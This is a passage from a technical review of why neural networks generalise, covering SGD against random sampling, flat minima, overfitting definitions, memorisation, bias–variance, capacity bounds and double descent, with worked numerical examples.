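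Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which is much larger than usual. This made the networks' scores so large that the loss almost vanished once they classified every training example correctly, and SGD practically stopped. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 small image networks, each trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not benefit from the smaller weights, because rescaling a layer's weights does not change the network's predictions. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from the networks found by guess and check, which already fit all 16 images,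 and it improved almost all of them.

These results partly support both sides. Chance is 50% in this task, so random networks that fit 16 images are 33 percentage points better than guessing, and SGD adds about 14 more. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guess and check, which suggests the optimiser was responsible. Making them deeper hurt guess and check, while SGD either got worse or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this mainly to the architecture. They could test only very small training sets, because a random function fits n two-way labels with a probability of 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in four billion for 32 examples.

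Theoretical work confirms that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a product of matrices must reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. They prove that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Guess and check improves towards perfect reconstruction as the number of matrices grows, at least in the linear case with suitably normalised weights. Gradient descent generalised well throughout their experiments. Their result on depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image networks, so neither is a general rule.

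Pakman and colleagues asked whether the size of the training set matters. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite, though very large. Their algorithm moves through these networks by flipping a few weights at a time, avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. This lets it estimate how many networks have each combination, including combinations too rare for guess and check to find. For the smallest of their three architectures, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images with the average test accuracy from gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

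| Dataset and number of training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Difference in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

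Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as those from carefully tuned SGD. The accuracy gap in percentage points does shrink, but it has to when both methods approach 100%. The ratio of error rates rose on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, but it fell on Fashion-MNIST. The other two networks show the same pattern. Gradient descent was still ahead in every comparison at 600 images. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

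The most recent theoretical result favours the volume hypothesis, with a condition. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose parameters are drawn evenly from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

w·d·W·D / n

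up to constants and logarithms. The large network can contain the small one in a great many ways, with leftover weights that can vary without much effect, and all these copies together take up far more volume than the fits that generalise badly. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the network has about nine million weights. The guarantee weakens but survives when some of the training labels are wrong. It also weakens as W grows, which fits the finding of Alexander and colleagues that very wide models can defeat random sampling. Nobody can run this sampling procedure on a realistic network, and an upper bound on its error does not exclude that gradient descent does better.

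Together, the experiments make it hard to defend either explanation alone. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose propose that each explains a different part of the outcome. They find that the volume hypothesis fails within a single basin, a connected region of low loss, because the chance that a common optimiser ends up in a given part of the basin is not proportional to that part's volume. They still consider the hypothesis a reasonable account of which basin training reaches.

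The two influences are also difficult to separate in principle, since which solution an optimiser reaches depends on how the model represents its inputs. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate this with curve fitting, where gradient descent relies most on the features with the largest values because they need the smallest weights. The same happens in the ten-example classifier. If the shared feature took the values ±0.1 instead of ±1, the model could represent the same functions, but in the maximum-margin solution the shared feature would contribute only 0.07 of each score instead of 0.73, so the model would fit the nine correct labels almost entirely by memorising them.

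### Flat minima

A related proposal, dating back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely raise the training loss, and the flat region takes up more volume in parameter space. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) object that most measures of flatness depend on how the network is parameterised. Many networks use rectifier units, which output positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 0.01 and the weights out of it by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the curvature of the loss along the incoming weights 10,000 times as large. Two networks that compute the same function, and so generalise equally well, can therefore differ in sharpness by any factor. This rules out flatness,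 measured in the usual ways, as the cause of good generalisation. Flatness may still correlate with generalisation among networks produced by ordinary training, and Pakman and colleagues report that it often does, but its causal role remains in dispute.

### Models that differ only in use

Held-out data can distinguish the solutions discussed so far, because some of them predict new inputs from the same source badly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

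The earlier classifier with two identical shared features, the boat and the water, has this problem. Its two shared weights always get the same updates, so any difference between their starting values remains. Suppose one training run starts with 0.5 on the boat and −0.5 on the water, and another starts with these values swapped. The sum of the two weights is the same in both runs at every step, so the runs have the same training loss and make the same predictions on every held-out photograph in which boats and water go together. On a photograph of a boat in a car park, the first run's prediction follows the boat and the second's follows the missing water, however long the training lasts. This difference comes only from the random starting values, and nobody would notice it until the test set included a boat on land.

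## What overfitting is, and the argument for stopping early

Held-out data show whether further training still improves a model's predictions on inputs from the same source, though they cannot reveal every fault. When training makes those predictions worse, people say the model is overfitting. They also use the word in other senses, so a training run can count as overfitting under one definition but not another.

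### Three definitions

Some researchers treat a large generalisation gap as overfitting. *Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN* (2025), for example, measures overfitting as the difference between a network's test and training scores, and reports −42.2% for the worst network. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, use what they call the textbook definition, in which accuracy rises on the training data while it falls on new data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines overfitting as what happens when the class of models is so flexible that the fitted model follows the noise in a finite sample. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) combines the last two definitions: a model overfits when it learns noise and generalises badly as a result.

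The gap can widen while the model improves, as it did up to epoch 4 in the first section's invented training run. A model with a smaller gap can also be worse. Differentially private training, for example, keeps the gap small by limiting how much any single example can influence the model. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites a comparison on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, in which the same models reached 82.7% test accuracy with private training and 92.8% without it.

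Fitting noise doesn't always do harm either, as the ten-example classifier with the wrong tenth label shows. The table gives its average loss on new examples when all their labels are correct and when one in ten is wrong, as in the training set.

| Steps | Training loss | New examples, all labels correct | New examples, one label in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 8 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.352 |
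| 39 | 0.118 | 0.106 | 0.325 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 0.00008 | 0.949 |

The model reproduces the wrong training label from step 34 onwards. If the new labels are all correct, the loss on them still keeps falling, so fitting the noise does no harm. If one new label in ten is wrong, the loss is lowest after 39 steps and then rises above its starting value. The error rate in this case stays at 10% throughout, which is the best any model could do, so the run overfits in cross-entropy but not in error rate.

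Overfitting can also happen when every label is correct. Suppose a hospital has correct diagnoses for six patients, and the three who are ill all happen to have been born in even years. A model that relies on year of birth will do badly on other patients.

Overfitting is most usefully defined by its result, as further fitting of the training data that raises the population loss or some other error of interest. Anyone who uses the word should name the error they mean.

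Even then, an average can hide losses in part of the data. Stern and colleagues count the test examples that a network classifies correctly at some epoch e but gets wrong at the end of training. If F is the share of such forgotten examples and L is the share that the network learns after epoch e, then

final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L − F

On standard image datasets without added label noise, test accuracy kept rising, so the networks learned at least as many test examples as they forgot, but they still forgot some. Three sizes of one network reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, and the larger ones forgot more. Random fluctuation explains some of the forgetting, but the networks had classified many of their final errors correctly for much of the training. Stern and colleagues call this local overfitting. It matters most when the forgotten examples have something in common, such as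 coming from one group of patients.

### Problems that look like overfitting

Underfitting is the opposite problem: the model has not yet captured the pattern that the training data share with new data. According to *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting*, another chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, its usual signs are a high training error and a small gap between training and validation error. More training helps only if the model can represent the pattern. *Mathematics of Data Science* distinguishes underfitting from model mismatch, such as fitting a straight line to a quadratic relationship, which more training cannot fix.

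Overconfidence is harder to tell apart from overfitting, because it also raises the validation loss. In the ten-example classifier, it accounts for the entire rise. If the model had only the shared weight, training would settle at a weight of 2.20, which gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9, the correct value when one label in ten is wrong. But the private weights fit the exception, so nothing in the training data stops the shared weight from growing. After a million steps it has reached 9.49, and each new example with a wrong label has a loss of about 9.5. Dividing every score by 4.3 would bring the average loss back to 0.325 without changing any predictions.

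Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the same thing in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) traces such cases to the cross-entropy loss, which a network can keep lowering by enlarging its weights even after it classifies the training examples correctly. Guo and colleagues favour correcting this with temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by one constant chosen on validation data. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) notes that, for linear classifiers on data they can separate perfectly, the validation loss can suggest overfitting while the underlying predictor is still improving.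 The rising loss matters when the probabilities need to be reliable, but stopping there might worsen a model used only to pick the most likely class.

A model can also fail because the data come from a new source. The same textbook chapter gives the hypothetical example of a model that is trained to predict the risk of death for patients at one hospital and then used at another. Even if the model has no generalisation gap at the first hospital, a stopping point chosen there may not suit the second.

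Memorisation needs a more exact definition. Feldman compares training with and without the example in question:

mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training on all the data) − P(correct on example i after training on all the data except i)

"Correct" here means agreeing with the recorded label, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Once the ten-example classifier fits all its labels, the value is 1 for the mislabelled example, because a model trained on the other nine would predict the opposite label. It is 0 for each of the other nine, whose labels the shared feature predicts anyway, so the average is 0.1. This equals the generalisation gap in error rate, since the model makes no errors on the training labels and 10% on new labels of the same quality. Feldman notes that the average value and the gap always agree in expectation over datasets. A large gap therefore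 means that the model has memorised many labels, but memorising them did not necessarily make its predictions on new inputs worse.

### The classical argument

The usual case for stopping early has five premises:

1. A finite sample contains accidents as well as the pattern it shares with new data.
2. The training loss rewards fitting either.
3. The model can fit the accidents.
4. Training fits the shared pattern first.
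5. Fitting the accidents makes predictions on new inputs worse.

Therefore, the best model appears before the training loss reaches its lowest value.

Premise 1 is close to certain for any sample of realistic size. *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting* gives the example of six tosses of a fair coin, four of which are class 1. Always predicting class 1 has an error of one third on this sample and one half on future tosses. Only 31% of six-toss samples split evenly, so most contain a misleading majority. The typical deviation from an even split shrinks as the sample grows, and with 10,000 tosses it is only half a percentage point. Premise 2 follows from the definition of the training loss.

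The other three premises depend on the case. Premise 3 depends on model size and the amount of data. Premise 4 depends partly on how strongly the inputs express the shared pattern. If the shared feature were ±0.1 instead of ±1, the first step in the ten-example classifier would move each score by 0.05 through the private weight and by only 0.004 through the shared one. Premise 5 fails whenever a model can fit noise harmlessly, as this classifier does when measured by error rate.

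Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Suppose that further training spoils the predictions on 2% of new inputs by fitting accidents in the training data, but corrects 5% by learning more of the shared pattern. The final model is then still the best. The conclusion follows only if, from some point on, the damage exceeds the remaining gains, or F > L in the notation of Stern and colleagues. Their image networks did not meet this condition on clean data. The conclusion also covers only the checkpoints of a single run, and a different training procedure might produce a better model than any of them.

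### Rare examples that a model has to memorise

The hardest cases for premise 5 are examples that look like accidents but are useful. A collection of bird photographs might contain thousands of sparrows and a single kiwi. If nothing in the other photographs identifies the kiwi as a bird, the model can label it correctly only by memorising it, which also helps the model label kiwis in future photographs.

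Feldman turns this idea into a model with N subpopulations. All members of a subpopulation have the same label, but the labels of other subpopulations may give little or no clue to it. The learner does not know how common each subpopulation is, only the general spread of frequencies. Failing to fit an example from a subpopulation that appears once in the training set then costs, on average, an additional error of

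τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a random subpopulation and n is the number of training examples. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once.

Feldman calculates how much accuracy a learner loses by not memorising when subpopulations follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Together these subpopulations make up about 8% of future cases. A learner that guesses among ten equally common classes gets a tenth of those cases right, so not memorising lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error is about 15%. With two classes, the loss is 4 points and the lowest possible error is 8.5%.

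Some of the lone examples come from subpopulations so rare that they will hardly ever appear again, so memorising them barely helps on new data. But the learner can't tell from a single example how common its subpopulation is, so it has to memorise the useless examples along with the useful ones. When the model has no label noise, fitting every training example is optimal. The best predictor then has the lowest possible training error and a large generalisation gap, contrary to the classical argument.

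Label noise changes this only partly. If a lone example's recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it is still the best choice, although the benefit shrinks as the label becomes more likely to be wrong. Memorising a wrong label in a well-represented subpopulation brings no benefit, because the other examples reveal the right answer. The tenth label of the small classifier is of this kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising errors may hurt when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets.

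Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training data, because removing one example at a time and retraining would have taken millions of training runs. For every training example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This let them estimate how much the networks memorised the example and how much it helped with each test example.

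On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. These examples were a mixture of unusual images, outliers and labelling errors, but removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images. When they removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all the drop came from the 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This fits the theory closely, because each memorised image helped with its own counterpart and little else.

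Part of the effect comes from how people collected the images. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which a truly new test set would not contain. More than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these were similar pictures taken separately. Removing an image is also more drastic than stopping early, since a network may learn something from an image before it fits the label. The experiment therefore shows that some memorised examples are valuable, but it does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by stopping at a given point. Feldman and Zhang expect any method that limits memorisation to reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups, and early stopping could be such a method.

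### How much a language model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) quantifies premise 3 for language models by defining memorisation in terms of compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so the paper measures how many bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the source. It calls this saving unintended memorisation. Under this definition, a model that can complete an addition it has never seen does not count as having memorised the answer.

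To measure capacity, they trained small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on random sequences, which gave the models nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision raised it by less than a tenth. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 random sequences.

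The figure is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. It also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to other small transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter as much. Both studies found that storage grows roughly in proportion to model size, and that finding is safer to rely on than either figure.

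Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text, with duplicates removed. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the loss on new text rose. Once the text exceeded that capacity, at around 100,000 sequences depending on the model, the loss fell quickly. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to use what the passages have in common.

This finding compares separately trained models with different amounts of data, so it doesn't show that a single run memorises first and generalises later. A model also doesn't always need to fill its capacity to generalise. The Inception network that fitted 50,000 random labels could have memorised the real ones too, but it still generalised when trained on them.

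The measurements do indicate when premise 3 fails for a dataset as a whole. Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 0.05% of the text. Their measurements also suggest that, for models with at least 100 training tokens per parameter, the loss on an average passage can no longer be used to tell whether it was in the training set. Such a model can still memorise particular passages, but it can't store the accidental details of the whole dataset.

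## Model size, sample size and the bias–variance trade-off

Whether a model can memorise the random quirks of its training set depends on its size and on the number of examples. Classical statistics predicts how much fitting those quirks increases error on new data. The prediction is exact for simple models, and it long appeared in textbooks as a reason to avoid any model large enough to fit its training set perfectly.

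### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that the labels follow y = g(x) + ε, where g is the true function and ε is noise with mean zero and variance s². Training on a random sample gives a fitted function f, which would come out differently on another sample. If f̄(x) is the average of f(x) over all samples of the same size, the error on a new example has three parts:

y − f(x) = ε + [g(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f(x)]

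Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and some cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because the noise in the new example is independent of the training sample and the last bracket has mean zero. This leaves

E[(y − f(x))²] = s² + (g(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²]

The expected squared error on new data is the sum of the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the model's predictions over many training sets, and variance measures how much the predictions depend on the particular training set.

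Accepting some bias can reduce an estimate's expected error. Suppose a quantity with true value 1 is estimated from four independent measurements, each with noise variance 4. Their average has no bias and a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 1. Half the average has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its expected squared error is 0.5.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat brought this decomposition into neural network research in 1992, and later papers such as *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) credit the bias–variance trade-off to them. The decomposition is an identity for squared loss. The trade-off is the further claim that larger models have less bias but more variance, and it can fail. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error alone cannot show whether the trade-off holds, because test error can fall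 while variance is still rising. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls "trade-off" a misnomer because a model can have both low bias and low variance, as an average of several models can, for example.

### Least squares with 100 examples

Linear regression is simple enough to calculate the variance exactly. Let each input consist of d independent standard normal numbers, with labels y = β·x + ε. If the n training inputs are the rows of a matrix X and n is larger than d, least squares returns

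β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The population loss exceeds the unavoidable s² by the squared length of β̂ − β. On average this equals s² times the expected trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs the expected value of that matrix is the identity divided by n − d − 1, so the excess error is

s²d / (n − d − 1)

With n = 100 and s² = 1, this is 0.11 at d = 10, 1.02 at d = 50 and 10 at d = 90. Over the same values of d, the expected training loss, s²(1 − d/n), falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1. At d = 90, the training loss is a tenth of the noise variance and the population loss is eleven times it.

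The model in this example has no bias because it uses every input that matters. If it left some out, they would act as additional noise. The expected loss would then be v(n − 1)/(n − d − 1), where v is the variance in the labels that the d inputs cannot explain. Adding another input lowers this loss only if the input explains more than 1/(n − d − 1) of v. With 100 examples, this threshold is 1.1% at d = 10 and 11% at d = 90. With 10,000 examples, it is about 0.01% for both values of d, so the best model gets larger as the data grow.

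### Bounds based on capacity

Another classical approach bounds the generalisation gap without assuming Gaussian inputs or a linear model. For a fixed list of H candidates and a loss between 0 and 1, the correction from the first section gives a margin of

√( (ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

which holds for all the candidates at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2²⁰ candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.03. The parameters of a neural network are continuous in theory, but a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, so the candidates can be counted after all. A million 32-bit parameters allow 2 to the power of 32 million networks. With 50,000 examples the margin is about 15, which is useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

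Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure that also works for continuous parameters. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, given the most favourable placement of the points. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points allow all sixteen labellings. The margin grows roughly as the square root of the VC dimension divided by n. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) quotes a version for networks of depth L and width h, proportional to Lh/√n. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 training examples, this is about 21, ignoring constants.

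Structural risk minimisation turns such bounds into a rule for choosing a model. It arranges the candidates in nested classes of increasing capacity, fits a model in each class and keeps the model with the lowest sum of training error and margin. Suppose classes of 2¹⁰, 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates reach training errors of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08 on 10,000 examples. If the three classes share δ = 0.05 equally, their margins are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.19. The middle class has the best guarantee, an error of at most 0.16, although the largest class fits the training data better. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes early stopping as an implicit form of the same capacity control.

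Networks that fit random labels are a problem for this approach. Rademacher complexity, a close relative of VC dimension, measures how well a class can fit random labels of +1 and −1 on the given inputs. For the networks of Zhang and colleagues, it is close to its maximum, where the bound permits any error rate. Yet the same networks generalised when trained on real labels.

### Past the point of exact fit

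The least-squares formula goes to infinity as d approaches n − 1. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one. Its excess error is

s²n / (d − n − 1) + |β|²(1 − n/d)

The first term comes from the noise, by the same calculation as before with n and d exchanged. The second is the signal that the solution misses. The solution is a combination of the n training inputs, so it can capture only the part of β in the n directions they span, which on average accounts for a fraction n/d of β's squared length.

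The table uses n = 100, s² = 1 and |β|² = 5. The last column gives large-sample approximations for fits with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, tuned separately for each d.

| Parameters d | Training loss | Noise term | Lost signal | Excess error | Excess error with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
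| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.67 | 3.71 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 3.51 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.6 |

When the number of parameters d is close to the number of training examples n, the training inputs barely vary in some directions, and fitting the noise along those directions takes very large weights. With more parameters, the model can fit the same noise with smaller weights, so the variance falls again. The test error therefore falls and rises as in the classical account, peaks near the point where an exact fit first becomes possible, and then falls a second time, a pattern researchers call double descent.

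In this table, the second descent reduces the excess error only to 4.61 at 1,000 parameters, while a model that predicts zero for every input has an excess error of 5. The second descent goes much further in an example from Wilson, where each feature is a copy of the label plus independent noise of variance 1. If the labels also have variance 1 and there are 100 examples, the lowest expected loss below the threshold is 0.040, at 49 features. With 1,000 features, the exact fit with the shortest weight vector has a loss of about 0.001, because it spreads its weight over all the features and their noise averages out. Whether the second descent goes below the first minimum therefore depends on whether short weight vectors suit the data.

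Lavie and colleagues found a similar dependence when they fitted three curves with polynomials. Below the threshold, the error depended heavily on the number of polynomials and not at all on their scaling. Above it, almost any large number of polynomials gave good results. Scaling now affected the error because it determined which polynomials contributed most to the shortest solution, but its effect was much smaller than that of the number of polynomials below the threshold.

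*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines how adding data can also increase error. With 90 parameters and the same signal and noise as in the table, the excess error rises from 3.5 with 50 examples to 10 with 100, then falls to 0.8 with 200.

The tuned penalty removes the peak. With 90 parameters and this penalty, going from 50 to 100 examples lowers the excess error from 2.9 to 1.6. Nakkiran, Venkat, Kakade and Ma reported this finding in a 2021 paper, *Optimal regularization can mitigate double descent*.

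### Experiments on model size and sample size

Physicists had reported such peaks by 1989, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) documents, but Belkin and colleagues named the phenomenon and made it widely known. In one experiment they classified 10,000 MNIST digits using random features, which are fixed random functions of the input that the model learns to weight. The test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak, and a model with infinitely many features did better than any finite one. They attribute the improvement to smoother functions. In a separate example with ten data points on a line, the scaled length of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

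Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. The curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters, which is the number of training examples multiplied by the ten classes. This network has that many parameters when it has about 50 hidden units. They infer that a network might need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, so many ImageNet networks would still be in the classical regime. This estimate looks doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues fitted nearly all of their random ImageNet labels with a network that had far fewer parameters.

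In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested larger networks. They trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with and without replacing some labels with random ones. With 15% label noise, the test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit its training set. Without added noise, there was only a plateau. On CIFAR-100, the peak appeared even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between the data and what the model can represent, and that label noise makes this mismatch worse.

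They also varied the amount of data. In German-to-English translation, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. The larger dataset lowered the error for most model sizes, but it also moved the peak in error towards larger models. For models near the new peak, this shift raised the error more than the extra data lowered it. Some image networks did not improve with four times as much data.

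Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. They conjecture that raising this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise or lower test error when the two are close. The definition covers the length of training as well as model size, so the conjecture also predicts double descent over training time. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot locate the peak in test error, because label noise moves the peak and neither measure depends on the true labels. However, the conjecture does not define "well below" and "well above", and the 10% cut-off for almost no training error is a heuristic choice. This makes the conjecture difficult to refute, since any unexpected rise in test error could be attributed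 to the complexity being close to the number of examples.

Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that early stopping helps only in a relatively narrow range of model sizes around the threshold. The linear example suggests that regularisation in general can help over a wider range, since the tuned penalty lowers the excess error by about 30% at both d = 50 and d = 150, well away from the peak.

Regularisation often removes the peak. *Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023) reports that the peak disappears when training randomly switches off some of the network's units. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no peak in many of their settings when they stopped each run at its best point, although one remained for CIFAR-100 without label noise. With this stopping rule, they never saw more data worsen test performance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such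 common practices may explain why studies of how language models improve with scale generally find no double descent. Double descent is good evidence against the old rule that an exact fit must generalise badly, but few people who tune their training will encounter the peak.

### Whether classical theory survives

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that capacity bounds have a more basic problem than being too large. These bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the largest gap between training and population loss over a whole class of models. Researchers had tried to tighten them by replacing the parameter count with measures such as how far the weights move during training. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST and found that these measures grow with the number of examples, n. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while two well-known bounds grew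 at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would be 3.3 times smaller and the bounds at least 6.6 times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger mini-batches.

They also prove that uniform convergence can fail for a linear classifier. As in the ten-example classifier, part of the input indicates the class, and the rest is noise that differs from example to example. The noise has far more dimensions than there are training examples, so the noise in any two examples is almost unrelated. After training, the score in favour of the correct class is about 36 on a training example, with 4 from the signal and 32 from the memorised noise. On a new example the noise contributes little, so the score is usually close to 4, which is enough for a correct prediction.

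Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the entire reversed dataset wrong. This dataset was as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all datasets and all classifiers that training might produce, so it cannot exclude such pairs of classifier and dataset and ends up close to 1. Restricting the class to the accurate classifiers that training returns does not help. Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a wide two-layer network, which made few errors on new data but misclassified a mirrored version of its training set, even when that set had as many as 60,000 points. They note that explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, might make uniform convergence bounds informative.

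Wilson takes the opposite position, that understanding deep learning never required new theory of generalisation. The bound he relies on replaces the number of candidates with a preference among them. Someone gives each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, it then holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

L_pop(h) ≤ L_train(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

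If all H models have equal weight, this bound is the one-sided version of the earlier one. Unequal weights make it tighter for the preferred models, however many others there are. A common choice is to give more weight to models with short descriptions. For a model whose compressed file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 500 bytes has a margin of 0.17, even if it has millions of parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a probability distribution over models. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

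Such a bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a model that reproduces them all needs a description at least that long. Its margin is therefore above 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference that excludes no model. In his main example, a polynomial of degree 15 is fitted with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. On three regression problems, it did at least as well as unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15, whatever the size of the training set.

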